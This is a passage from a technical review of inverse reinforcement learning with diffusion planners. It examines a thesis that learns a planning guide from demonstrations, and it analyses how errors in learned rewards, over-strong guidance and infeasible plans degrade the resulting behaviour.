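The learned reward for the large maze matches the true reward about as well as the one for the U-shaped maze does, yet the success rate is less than a third as high. Policy training may be responsible, since larger mazes are harder to learn even with a good reward. Alternatively, the learned reward may be wrong in a few places that matter, such as the entrance to the correct corridor.

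The success rate also depended heavily on the margin by which an expert action must outscore slightly altered ones. In the U-shaped maze, the success rate was 98% with a margin of 1, but 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2. The theory gives no reason to prefer 1, and someone with only demonstrations could not compare success rates to find it. The margin is also hard to reconcile with a soft-optimal expert, who sometimes takes an action when a slightly different one would be better.

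In a final test, Chen and colleagues varied the reference policy, which stands in for the missing base planner. They compared a uniform reference, which the entropy model of Cao and colleagues in effect uses, with a Gaussian one on three simulated robots. The experts were trained with SAC, which suits the soft-optimality assumption. The figures show the return as a share of the expert's.

| Task | Uniform reference | Gaussian reference |
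|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 90% | 66% |
| Walker2d | 84% | 81% |
| Hopper | 83% | 94% |

Neither reference is better on every task. If an expert often makes small movements, we attribute them to the reward when the reference is uniform, and to habit when the reference already favours small movements. Chen and colleagues note that we generally cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward using demonstrations alone.

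## Does training a guide to reproduce demonstrations recover the reward?

The reward that Chen and colleagues recovered depended on the reference policy they assumed. A trained base planner can replace that assumption because its behaviour is known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Generative Planning Models in Trajectory Space* uses such a planner and looks for the guide that turns its plans into the expert's.

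The September 2024 thesis has not been peer reviewed. Oliveira's CV lists a paper version with four co-authors as a manuscript in preparation for the ICLR 2026 conference, and a poster at a summer school in July 2025. Oliveira's *Projects* page still lists the work as a thesis, and neither page mentions a published version.

### Adjusting the guide until the plans match

The base planner stays fixed throughout. The guide is a neural network $R_\phi$ that assigns a return to a trajectory, and training adjusts its parameters $\phi$. Oliveira cuts the demonstrations into pieces of $K$ steps (10 in the mazes) and then repeats the following:

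1. Take a piece $\tau_e$ of a demonstration.
2. Fill an array with noise and set its first state to the first state of the piece.
3. Denoise the array with the base planner, using the current guide to shift it as in Diffuser.
4. Keep the first $K$ steps of the finished plan.
5. Measure the mismatch between those steps and the piece.
6. Work out how each parameter of the guide affected the mismatch, going back through the denoising steps, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

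The guide affects the plan only through its slope. If the mismatch $L$ is the squared error and $\tau^0$ is the finished plan, the derivative in step 6 is

$$\nabla_\phi L = 2\,(\tau^0-\tau_e)^\top\left[\frac{\partial \tau^0}{\partial \tau^1}\,\frac{\partial \tau^1}{\partial\phi} + \alpha\,\Sigma\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\phi}\nabla_\tau R_\phi(\tau^1)\right].$$

The last term is the guide's effect at the final denoising step. The other term contains the effects of all the earlier steps, each of which contributes a similar expression.

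Training therefore relies on a second derivative, which describes how a slope changes with the parameters. Oliveira's network uses ReLU units, so its output is piecewise linear and its slope is constant within each piece. The biases affect the slope only by moving the boundaries between pieces, so this loss provides no gradient for them. Training can move the boundaries only indirectly, by changing the weights.

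Sampling a plan replaces the policy search in classical IRL, but training then requires a long backward pass, through 64 denoising steps in the smallest maze. Oliveira leaves open whether truncating this pass would make training more stable.

### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest of Oliveira's three measures is the mean squared error between each plan and the piece of demonstration that supplied its first state. This error is a poor target when behaviour is random. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle at position −1 half the time and at +1 the other half. A planner that does the same will differ from the demonstration by 2 in half the comparisons, so its mean squared error is 2. A planner that always runs into the obstacle, at position 0, has an error of only 1. Oliveira acknowledges that the average of two trajectories may not be feasible.

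A milder version of this problem arises whenever the plans vary. Their variance adds to the error, so training can reduce the error by making the plans more uniform than the expert's. Even if the true reward is a perfect guide, it generally doesn't minimise this loss.

The other two measures are versions of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a whole batch of plans with a batch of demonstration pieces:

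$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are plans, $y$ and $y'$ are pieces of demonstrations, and the kernel $k$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical trajectories down to almost 0 for very different ones. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the obstacle example, with $k = e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between two trajectories, the squared MMD is 0 for the faithful planner and 0.83 for the colliding one.

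Apart from the length scale, that kernel is the Matérn kernel with the smoothness Oliveira chose. The alternative, a Gaussian kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, falls much faster at long range. As a plan at a distance of 5 moves towards a demonstration, the Matérn similarity rises at a rate of about 0.007 per unit of distance, and the Gaussian similarity at about 0.00002. Training with the Gaussian kernel therefore gets very little signal from plans that are far from the demonstrations.

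### What a perfect match leaves open

Even if training succeeds completely, so that the plans have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the learned return can still be far from the true return.

The sampler overwrites the first state of the plan after every denoising step, so adding any function of that state to the learned return does not change any plan. For example, the guide could score every trajectory that starts on the left of the maze a million points higher than any that starts on the right, and the loss would be the same.

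The loss also covers only the first ten steps of each plan, out of 128 in the smallest maze. The planner denoises all the steps together, so the guide's gradient on the other 118 steps affects the first ten. The demonstrations constrain that gradient only through this indirect effect.

More generally, a guide can have the right slope almost everywhere but the wrong values. For example, if the true return is the ball's final position in a corridor five units long, a learned return could rise at the same rate but drop back to 0 at every whole number. Small steps that raise the learned return would nearly always raise the true return too. But if the final positions are spread evenly along the corridor, the correlation between the two returns is only 0.2, an ERC distance of 0.63.

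### Nine demonstrations in the U-Maze

Oliveira first tested the method in U-Maze, a small maze, and replaced the usual goal reward with $5x + 5y$. This reward is highest in the bottom right corner and has the same slope everywhere, so few rewards would be easier to use for guidance.

Oliveira generated the demonstrations by steering the base planner with the true reward, recording nine rollouts, three from each of three starting points. The true reward makes this same planner behave exactly like the demonstrator, so a perfect guide exists, an advantage few real applications would have.

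The nine rollouts gave 270 ten-step pieces. Since the batch size was also 270, the 100 epochs of training updated the guide only 100 times. Oliveira then ran the guided planner from five starting points. Oliveira computed the ERC distance by sampling trajectories from the base planner's training data and comparing their returns under the learned and true rewards.

The table converts the ERC distances to correlations. The last column gives the chance that the learned return ranks two random trajectories correctly, assuming the learned and true returns are jointly normal. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

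| Method | True return | ERC distance | Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner, no guide | 2,710 | – | – | – |
| Guided by the true reward | 3,570 | – | – | – |
| Learned guide, squared error | 3,578 | 0.689 | 0.05 | 52% |
| Learned guide, Gaussian MMD | 3,564 | 0.652 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Learned guide, Matérn MMD | 3,557 | 0.457 | 0.58 | 70% |
| Behaviour cloning | 3,536 | – | – | – |
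| GAIL | 3,782 | – | – | – |
| AIRL | 3,724 | 0.719 | −0.03 | 49% |

Judged by behaviour, all three learned guides worked as well as the true reward. They closed between 99% and 101% of the gap between the unguided planner and the one guided by the true reward, and the differences between the guides are well within the noise.

The guides seem to differ greatly in how well they describe the reward. Returns from the squared-error guide are almost uncorrelated with the true returns, and those from the Gaussian guide are barely correlated. If each correlation was computed from 100 trajectories, its margin of error is about 0.2, so only the Matérn guide is clearly better than an unrelated reward. Even that guide is not especially good. A reward of $5x$, which ignores the vertical direction, would have a correlation of about 0.71 if the horizontal and vertical parts of the return varied equally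 and independently.

The Matérn guide has by far the best correlation of the three guides but the lowest return, so the returns would not have helped in choosing between them either.

Oliveira concludes that the method learns a reward closer to the true one than AIRL does. The evidence is good for the Matérn guide but weak for the other two guides. AIRL shows the same mismatch between reward accuracy and behaviour, since its learned reward has a near-zero correlation with the true reward but its return is among the highest in the table.

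The thesis also describes the guided behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, but GAIL earned 6% more than the planner guided by the true reward. Oliveira attributes the difference to the base planner, whose training data rarely include going straight to a corner and staying there. Its plans also keep well away from walls, as the recorded trajectories did. This may explain why the guided planner falls short of the optimum, but not how GAIL and AIRL outperformed it after learning from its demonstrations. The different starting points may account for some of the gap.

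### Could the correlations be misleading?

ERC may understate how much of the reward the guides recovered, because it can penalise errors in how the return depends on the starting state, which don't harm planners or policies. Gleave and colleagues showed that potential shaping can change the ERC distance arbitrarily when trajectories start in different states. Oliveira's training leaves even more freedom, since it places no constraint on how the learned return depends on the starting state.

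Suppose a guide has learned the true return plus an unrelated offset for each starting state. To reduce the correlation from 1 to 0.58, the offset would need a standard deviation 1.4 times that of the true returns. That is plausible, so the Matérn guide could be much better than it looks. To reduce the correlation to 0.05, an unrelated offset would need a standard deviation about 20 times that of the true returns. A smaller offset could have the same effect if it cancelled the true differences between starting states. For example, a ball that starts near the bottom right corner tends to earn more under this reward, so an offset that penalised those starts would remove much of the correlation.

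The test trajectories also matter, because Oliveira tested the guides on trajectories that wander through the maze but trained them on plans starting from states along nine paths to one corner. The guides may be accurate near those paths and arbitrary elsewhere. Arbitrary values elsewhere would be a real fault in the reward, like the false goal in the Mirage test.

The sawtooth example suggests another possibility, in which the guide's gradients point the right way locally but its values are wrong from one part of the maze to another. This would do little harm to gradient guidance, but it would matter a great deal if someone used the same function to choose among finished plans.

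Computing the correlation separately for each starting state would remove the harmless offsets and leave the other errors. Oliveira instead recommends computing STARC distances before drawing stronger conclusions, but found no open-source implementation of them.

It is too early to judge the guides firmly without such a test. But it is already clear that the three guides differ widely in how well they agree with the true return, and that this difference did not show in the planner's behaviour.

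### A running robot

Oliveira also tried a larger maze, where the demonstrations were flawed. HalfCheetah has better demonstrations but is a harder task. In it, a two-dimensional robot runs by applying torque to six joints, and the reward is the distance it moves forward minus a tenth of the squared size of its action.

The base planner learned from 200 low-scoring runs of 1,000 steps each. The demonstrations were 100,000 four-step pieces from runs by an agent fully trained with SAC. A perfect guide may not exist here, because the expert was not a guided version of the base planner.

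Oliveira computed the ERC distance on unseen samples, half from the low-scoring data and half from the expert. This should be an easy test, since a reward that was merely higher for the expert's running would correlate well with the true reward. The scores for the learned guides are the best from checkpoints saved every ten epochs.

| Method | True return | ERC distance | Correlation | Average action size |
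|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner, no guide | 276 | – | – | 1.77 |
| Learned guide, squared error | −39 | 0.758 | −0.15 | 1.45 |
| Learned guide, Gaussian MMD | −33 | 0.807 | −0.30 | 1.25 |
| Learned guide, Matérn MMD | −20 | 0.698 | 0.03 | 2.48 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,658 | – | – | – |
| GAIL | 998 | – | – | – |
| AIRL | 1,298 | 0.757 | −0.15 | – |

All three guides made the planner much worse than it was without a guide. None of the learned rewards has a meaningful positive correlation with the true one, and the Gaussian guide tends to rate better samples lower. AIRL's reward correlates no better with the true reward, although its policy runs well.

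The absolute scores should be interpreted with caution. The expert demonstrations have an average return of 1,002. Behaviour cloning, which copies those demonstrations, beat that average by 65%, and AIRL beat it by 30%. Oliveira calls this surprising and suggests that cloning benefits from a nearly fixed starting state, while AIRL acts more consistently on what it has learned. A fixed start could explain why cloning matches the expert, but probably not why it does so much better. Copying the average action may have removed some of the expert's random variation, or Oliveira may have calculated the two sets of returns differently.

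The amounts of data are also unclear. Oliveira says that the baselines trained on as many transitions as the guides, but gives the baselines 1,600 runs of 1,000 steps, which is 1.6 million transitions, and the guides only 400,000. The baselines' total also exceeds the one million transitions in the expert dataset. At least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Why did the guides fail?

Two of the guides produced smaller actions than the unguided planner, and the guide with the largest actions had the least bad return. These results don't support Oliveira's initial suspicion that the guided robot was making very large movements and being penalised for them.

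Oliveira suggests that the robot falls over and receives only penalties while it tries to get up. This explanation fits the numbers only under some ways of calculating the return. An average action size of 1.45 incurs a penalty of at least 0.21 per step, or 210 over 1,000 steps, yet the squared-error guide's return was only −39. Either the robot earned some reward by moving forward, or the returns are discounted. With the discount factor of 0.99 used for this task, the same penalty would total about 21.

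Another possible cause is that Oliveira's guide doesn't receive the noise level as an input. An exact guide has to change as denoising proceeds. Suppose a plan is a single number $x$ with a standard normal distribution under the base planner, and its return is $cx$. At noise level $i$, the exact guide has slope $c\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$, where $\bar\alpha_i$ is the fraction of the noisy plan's variance that comes from the clean plan. The slope is almost zero at the start of denoising and reaches $c$ at the end. Without the noise level, Oliveira's guide cannot make this adjustment reliably.

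In the U-Maze, withholding the noise level from the guide did no harm because the demonstrator's guide didn't receive it either. For HalfCheetah, Oliveira tried a guide that did receive the noise level, and it learned nothing even after some informal tuning. The missing noise level therefore can't be the only problem, although it may be one of several.

The short plans are a more convincing explanation, but Oliveira didn't test longer ones. Each plan has four steps of 0.05 seconds, a fifth of a second in total, and most of the reward for a good movement comes later. The log ratio between an expert and a base planner shows that the ideal guide for such a plan includes the value of its last state. Here that value would outweigh the reward within the plan, so the guide would mainly have to learn how much future reward to expect from the robot's final posture and speed. Janner and colleagues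 used 32-step plans in their main locomotion experiments.

Oliveira also mentions the small guidance scale (0.001, compared with 0.1 in the mazes) and the small number of denoising steps (20, compared with 64 in the U-Maze), either of which could make the guide too weak. But a guide that was only too weak would have left the return near the base planner's 276, and these guides changed the behaviour drastically. Training can also compensate for a small guidance scale by making the guide steeper.

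Training was unstable. The loss spiked repeatedly, especially with MMD, and informal tuning did not fix this. The gradients and weights looked mostly normal, but Oliveira did not analyse them systematically. The instability may result from one of the other problems, since the loss passes through many denoising steps before it reaches the guide.

The starting states may also have contributed. During training, every plan began in a state from the expert's runs, usually at high speed, where the base planner had little experience. The guide therefore learned to correct the base planner's mistakes in unfamiliar states. In the test, the robot started almost at rest, where those corrections may have been wrong.

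Oliveira reports no HalfCheetah run guided by the true reward. Such a run narrowed the possible causes in the U-Maze, and here it would have shown whether the fault lay with the learned guide or with the planner or its settings. Nuti and colleagues slightly improved a HalfCheetah planner with a learned reward, so the task itself doesn't rule out this kind of steering.

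## How far can an error in the guide move the plan from the optimum?

Oliveira's guides steered the planner well in the U-Maze and badly on HalfCheetah, although most of them correlated poorly with the true return in both tasks. The average size of a guide's error is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms the plan. The harm also depends on which plans the guide misjudges and how the sampler uses the guide to generate plans.

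### A small error on every plan

Suppose that the learned return $\hat R$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true return $R$, and that the planner samples exactly, in proportion to base probability times $\exp(\hat R)$. Of all possible distributions $q$ over plans, this one maximises

$$J_{\hat R}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\hat R] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_B),$$

which is the average learned return minus the divergence (the average log ratio) from the base planner.

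Let $J_R$ be the same objective with the true return. Call the distribution that maximises $J_{\hat R}$ $\hat q$, and the one that maximises $J_R$ $q^*$. The divergence is the same in both objectives, so for any $q$ they differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} J_R(\hat q) &\ge J_{\hat R}(\hat q) - \varepsilon \\ &\ge J_{\hat R}(q^*) - \varepsilon \\ &\ge J_R(q^*) - 2\varepsilon. \end{aligned}$$

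The first and last lines replace one return with the other, and the middle line holds because $\hat q$ is the best distribution for the learned return. Steering with the learned return therefore falls short of the optimum by at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound depends on the reward's scale, unlike the regret bounds for reward distances.

When the error is small, the loss is much less than $2\varepsilon$. The loss equals the divergence of $\hat q$ from $q^*$, which is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$ by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities. With an error of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.005, whereas the first bound gives 0.2. An error that is the same for every plan causes no loss. If a guide overrates every plan by between 99 and 101, the shared error of 100 has no effect and the effective $\varepsilon$ is 1.

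Both bounds apply to the combined objective, but the return alone can fall much further. Suppose one plan has a true return of 100 and a base probability of $e^{-100}$, and all other plans return 0. A planner steered by the true return picks the good plan half the time, for an average return of 50. If the learned return is 0.5 too low for that plan and 0.5 too high for the others, the planner picks it 27% of the time and the average return drops to 27. The objective falls by only 0.11, because the plans also stay closer to the base.

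### A small error on average

Researchers rarely know the largest error of a learned return. They train and test it on an average, which gives no such guarantee.

Suppose a bad behaviour has a base probability of 0.001, a true return of 0 and a learned return of 10. Every other behaviour has a true return of 1, which the guide has learned correctly. The mean squared error is $0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.1$. But steering multiplies each behaviour's probability by the exponential of its learned return, which is about 22,000 for the bad behaviour and 2.7 for the others, before normalising. The steered planner therefore picks the bad behaviour 89% of the time, and the average true return falls from 0.999 to 0.11.

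The outcome depends strongly on the guidance scale:

| Guidance scale | Plans with the bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | over 99.9% |

A planner that generates plans without guidance and keeps the one with the highest learned return is safer here, at least when it generates few plans. It picks the bad behaviour whenever that behaviour appears among the plans, which happens 5% of the time with 50 plans and 63% of the time with 1,000.

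If the bad behaviour were rarer still, its learned return could be even more wrong without raising the mean squared error. If every plan has a base probability of at least $p$, the error in any plan's learned return is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}/p}$. With $p = 0.001$, guaranteeing an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would require a mean squared error of 0.00025, 400 times smaller than in the example.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for learned rewards in general, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as the divergence term does here.

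*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates how the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Its example has five possible outputs, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the average true reward under the base distribution is 0.3085. A flawed reward overrates two bad outputs that are rare under the base distribution. As the weight on this reward increases, the average true reward first climbs to about 0.67 and then falls, reaching 0.398 at a weight of 20. When the best of many samples is selected instead, the true reward peaks at about 0.68 and eventually falls to 0.10.

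A method that could adjust only one bounded parameter did better with this flawed reward, ending at 0.603. With a different flawed reward, which overrated an already common output, the same method reached a true reward of only 0.042 while the flawed reward was 0.870. Staying close to the base planner protects against errors on rare plans, but it doesn't help if the base planner often generates the plans the guide overrates.

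### Rewards beyond the demonstrations

A reward learned from demonstrations is likely to be most wrong about behaviour the expert never shows, because the demonstrations don't constrain it there. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this problem reward extrapolation error. Their paper, *CLARE*, studies offline IRL, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot act in the environment.

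Their remedy is to make the reward pessimistic about unfamiliar behaviour. It uses a set of lower-quality recordings as well as the expert's. CLARE first learns a model of the environment from both, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Update the reward. Raise it on the expert's state-action pairs and on other recorded pairs where the environment model seems reliable. Lower it on whatever the current policy does inside the model. Where the model is too uncertain, cancel the increase for expert pairs as well.
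2. Improve the policy on the updated reward inside the model, while keeping it close to recorded behaviour.

A threshold $u$ determines how much uncertainty counts as too much, and a lower threshold makes the method more cautious.

Yue and colleagues also bound how far any policy $\pi$ can fall short of the expert:

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^\pi}\big[D(T,\hat T)\big] + 2D(\hat\rho^\pi,\tilde\rho^E) + 2D(\tilde\rho^E,\rho^E).$$

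Here $J$ is the average true reward per step, weighted by the discount factor, and each reward lies between −1 and 1. $D$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The first term measures how much the environment model $\hat T$ differs from the real transition rule $T$ in the states the policy visits. The second compares the policy's behaviour in the model with the demonstrations, and the third compares the demonstrations with the expert's full behaviour.

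With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier on the first term is 198. An average model error of 0.01 therefore adds 1.98 to the bound, although the difference between the two policies cannot exceed 2. The theorem supports imitating the expert where the model is accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the learned reward is correct, because that reward doesn't appear in the bound.

The experiments used 10,000 state-action pairs for each of four simulated robots. The table shows raw scores averaged across the robots. The naive method combines maximum entropy IRL with COMBO, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. IQ-Learn is an offline IRL method.

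| Data | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning | Naive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half expert, half random | 1,960 | 164 | −97 | −105 |
| Half expert, half medium | 3,629 | 1,727 | 1,786 | 3 |
| All expert | 4,128 | 2,356 | 1,286 | 26 |

The expert data averaged 6,134. COMBO is already designed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions, so the naive method's failure suggests that cautious policy training isn't enough if the reward is wrong. The comparison with behaviour cloning is less informative because cloning must have copied the poor data too. It did far worse when the non-expert half of the data was random, even though both mixed datasets contain the same amount of expert data.

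Performance generally improved as Yue and colleagues lowered $u$ from 1.0 to 0.1, although the effect varied between tasks. They also used the learned reward to train new agents in the real environment. These agents learned well, and more steadily than agents trained on the true reward. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on risky behaviour.

Diffusion planners have some of this caution built in, because the base planner seldom generates unfamiliar plans. The example with the rare behaviour shows that it may still generate them too often.

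### Right values, wrong slopes

The $2\varepsilon$ bound assumes exact sampling, but a guided planner follows gradients. A small error in the learned return can change its gradient greatly, and can even make it slope the wrong way almost everywhere. Suppose the true return is the ball's final position $x$ along a corridor. Divide the corridor into pieces of length 0.1. On each piece, let the learned return fall from the highest true value on that piece to the lowest, then jump up by 0.2 where the next piece starts. The learned return is never more than 0.1 wrong, so an exact sampler would lose almost no return. But its slope is −1 nearly everywhere when it should be +1, so a planner following the slope would push the ball backwards. A neural network can't jump, but it can rise steeply over a very short distance, with almost the same effect.

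Here the guide has the right values but the wrong slope, the reverse of the sawtooth in the previous section. A test that correlates returns would detect the sawtooth's error but not this one.

Noise can remove the reversed slopes. If an unfinished plan could still end at many positions across several pieces, the exact guide averages over all of them, and the average rises in the right direction. The reversed slopes reappear only when little noise remains, and by then the sampler makes only small changes. The danger is greatest when a planner applies a return function trained on finished plans directly to noisy ones. Even the true reward can steer poorly, as it did in Oliveira's larger maze.

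Unlike training on values, the gradient matching of Nuti and colleagues directly protects against this, at least on the noisy trajectories used in training.

### The right guide for a noisy plan

A guide trained on noisy plans can also be wrong in a more systematic way. The exact guide at a noisy step is the soft value, $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp R]$, but *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual training method doesn't learn it. Diffuser trains its guide to predict the finished plan's return from the noisy plan with the smallest squared error, and the best such prediction is the expected return, $\mathbb{E}[R]$.

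If a noisy plan is equally likely to end with a return of 0 or 4, the expected return is 2 and the exact guide is 3.33. This difference matters because it varies with the probability of a return of 4; a constant difference would do no harm. The table shows both quantities and how fast each rises with that probability.

| Probability of return 4 | Expected return | Exact guide | Slope of expected return | Slope of exact guide |
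|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 4 | 34.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.90 | 4 | 1.1 |

The usual guide pulls towards the good outcome about nine times too weakly when that outcome is unlikely and nearly four times too strongly when it is likely, so no single guidance scale can correct both errors.

Lu, Chen and colleagues propose contrastive energy prediction (CEP) to learn the exact guide. CEP takes several clean samples, adds the same level of noise to each, and gives each a share proportional to $\exp(R)$, where $R$ is its return. The guide scores the noisy samples, and the same formula converts those scores into a second set of shares. Training makes the second set match the first. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the learned guide's gradient is exact. In practice, the exponentials can make training unstable, so CEP normalises the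 shares within each batch, which introduces a bias that shrinks as the batch grows.

They tested the method on a diffusion policy guided by learned action values, which averaged 86.6 on nine locomotion tasks. They list Diffuser at 75.3, slightly below the 77.5 that Janner and colleagues report. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exact guidance, because Diffuser plans whole trajectories and their policy chooses single actions. A competing diffusion policy, Diffusion-QL, scored 75.6 with one candidate action and 86.3 when it chose the best of 50, which is about as well as exact guidance did with one.

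Plug-in guidance, which applies the return to the average finished plan, is also inexact because of the Jensen gap. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) finds that, in simple Gaussian cases, estimates of this kind cause substantial reward hacking, in which samples score too high on the reward and lose realism.

A calculation shows how this can happen with a perfect reward. Suppose a plan is a single number whose finished value has mean $m$ and variance $v$, given the noisy plan. If the return is $-\tfrac{k}{2}(x-a)^2$, the exact guide is, up to a constant,

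$$-\frac{k}{2}\,\frac{(m-a)^2}{1+kv}.$$

Plug-in guidance leaves out the division by $1+kv$. With $k=10$ and $v=0.5$, its pull towards the peak is six times as strong as it should be. Raising the guidance scale has the same effect as raising $k$, so it increases the excess.

Plug-in guidance also works poorly for choosing between distant groups of plans. Suppose two groups are equally common, and every plan in the first has a return of 0 while every plan in the second has a return of 4. Exact guidance would choose the second group 98% of the time. But once an unfinished plan has settled in one group, the return is flat around it, so the plug-in guide has no gradient to move it towards the other. *Are we really tilting?* recommends a schedule that weakens the reward during denoising to prevent reward hacking within a group. To choose between groups, it recommends generating several samples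 and keeping the best. This helps to explain why selecting among samples did so well in the large comparison of planners by Lu, Han and colleagues.

### Too much guidance

Most recent measurements of over-optimised guidance come from image generators. *CoDe* (2025) shows images from a sampler that compares $N$ candidates at each denoising step, using a reward for compressibility. As $N$ rose from 20 to 100, the images received a high reward but stopped looking like natural pictures. They roughly kept the colours of the reference image but lost its style. This sampler uses no gradient, so inaccurate reward gradients can't be the only cause of over-optimisation.

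*GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that learned rewards and true quality typically improve together only briefly during fine-tuning, after which further optimisation can reduce true quality. A heavy penalty on divergence from the original model delays this decline but also slows the improvement in true quality. The guidance scale controls the same trade-off, although the parallel is imperfect because guidance leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

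*Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) identifies a cause of guide error specific to denoising. Reward models learn from clean samples, but unfinished samples contain noise that puts them outside the region the clean ones cover. Reward models often overestimate rewards there, so the guide pulls samples towards false peaks. The paper adds a correction that keeps samples near the data, which reduces the inflated rewards.

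Strong guidance can distort samples even when the guide and the base model are exact. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in a mixture of Gaussian clusters, stronger guidance towards one cluster moves samples away from the others and bunches them together. If three clusters lie on a line and the guide points to the middle one, very strong guidance can split that cluster in two. The split appears at weaker guidance when the sampler takes larger denoising steps, so part of the distortion comes from approximating a continuous process with a limited number of steps.

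In planning, the best guidance scale can also change between tasks. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* uses several tasks in the same maze, where a ball must collect a piece of gold on its way to the goal. The best scale depended on how far the gold lay from the shortest route.

### Plans that cannot be carried out

Return guidance alone doesn't stop a planner from generating routes through walls. If the learned return depends only on where the plan ends, a route through a wall gets the same score as a route around it that ends in the same place.

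Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, detect infeasible plans with the planner's own denoiser. They add noise to a finished plan, remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. The average distance over several attempts is the restoration gap. The denoiser can rebuild a feasible plan fairly closely from pieces it has learned, but it tends to turn an infeasible plan into a different one. In the large maze, plans that crossed walls had larger gaps than normal plans, and plans with larger gaps performed worse when executed.

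Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold on the gap can keep both false alarms and missed detections below a chosen rate. The proof assumes that the score is much longer for every impossible plan than for any normal one, by a margin that depends on the number of values in the plan. For a 384-step maze plan, which has 2,304 values, keeping both error rates below 10% requires a margin of at least $195/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The score of a noisy training plan is typically at most $48/\sigma$ long, so this assumption is demanding, and the measured results are better evidence than the proof that the method works.

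To repair plans, Lee and colleagues train a network to predict the gap, then subtract the gradient of its prediction from the guide. The last column of the table shows the results with an added regulariser, explained below.

| Task | Diffuser | With gap guidance | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 108.6 | 108.8 | 109.5 |
| Medium maze | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Large maze | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
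| Locomotion, mean of nine tasks | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Block stacking, mean of two tasks | 48.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 |

The gains are largest where Diffuser produces more impossible plans, as in the large maze. In locomotion, three of the nine tasks account for about 95% of the improvement.

The network that predicts the gap is itself a learned guide, and the planner can exploit its errors. When Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget in the large maze, plans guided without a regulariser got worse. The regulariser measures how much each part of the plan contributes to the predicted gap and penalises predictions that depend on a few isolated transitions. Performance was better with it at every strength they tried.

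Another approach is to train the base planner to generate fewer impossible plans. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, learn a transition model from the recordings and penalise the planner when a state in its plan differs from the model's prediction. They also give more weight to recorded trajectories with high returns, and add a loss that raises the return predicted by a learned reward model. They report better results than earlier diffusion planners. If the reward were inferred from demonstrations, the last two changes would be risky because they would build the reward's errors into the base planner, which otherwise limits how far a bad guide can move the plans.

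*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two checks by first discarding generated trajectories that fit the environment's dynamics poorly and then ranking the rest by predicted return. A high predicted return therefore can't make up for a plan that goes through a wall. But this wouldn't stop the rare bad behaviour in the earlier example if that behaviour is physically possible.

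### Adding up the errors

A theorem reviewed by Chen, Mei and colleagues separates the errors in the reward from those in the generator. A diffusion model receives a target reward $a$ and generates samples intended to reach it. The true reward of a sample is $g + h$, where $g$ measures its quality and $h$ is a penalty, zero or negative, for leaving the region where real data lie. The shortfall then satisfies

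$$a - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[g+h] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P_a}|\hat g - g| \;+\; \big|\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[g]\big| \;+\; \big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[h]\big|.$$

$P_a$ is the ideal distribution of samples whose estimated reward $\hat g$ equals $a$, and $\hat P_a$ is the distribution the trained model produces. The bound follows from replacing the estimated reward with the true one, then replacing the ideal samples with the generated ones, and then adding the penalty. In a planner, the three terms would correspond to a wrong reward, a base planner that generates feasible plans in the wrong proportions, and infeasible plans.

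The first term averages the reward error over the samples the model is steered towards, which may be very different from the training data. In the example with the rare behaviour, the average absolute error is 0.01 under the base planner but 8.9 under the steered one. A higher target widens this difference because it requires samples further from the training data.

Chen, Mei and colleagues say that the first term is often the largest and depends on the number of samples with reward labels, while the other two terms depend on the number of samples without them. A learner with only demonstrations has no reward labels. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so more demonstrations may not shrink the first term to zero.

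### Planners designed to limit the damage

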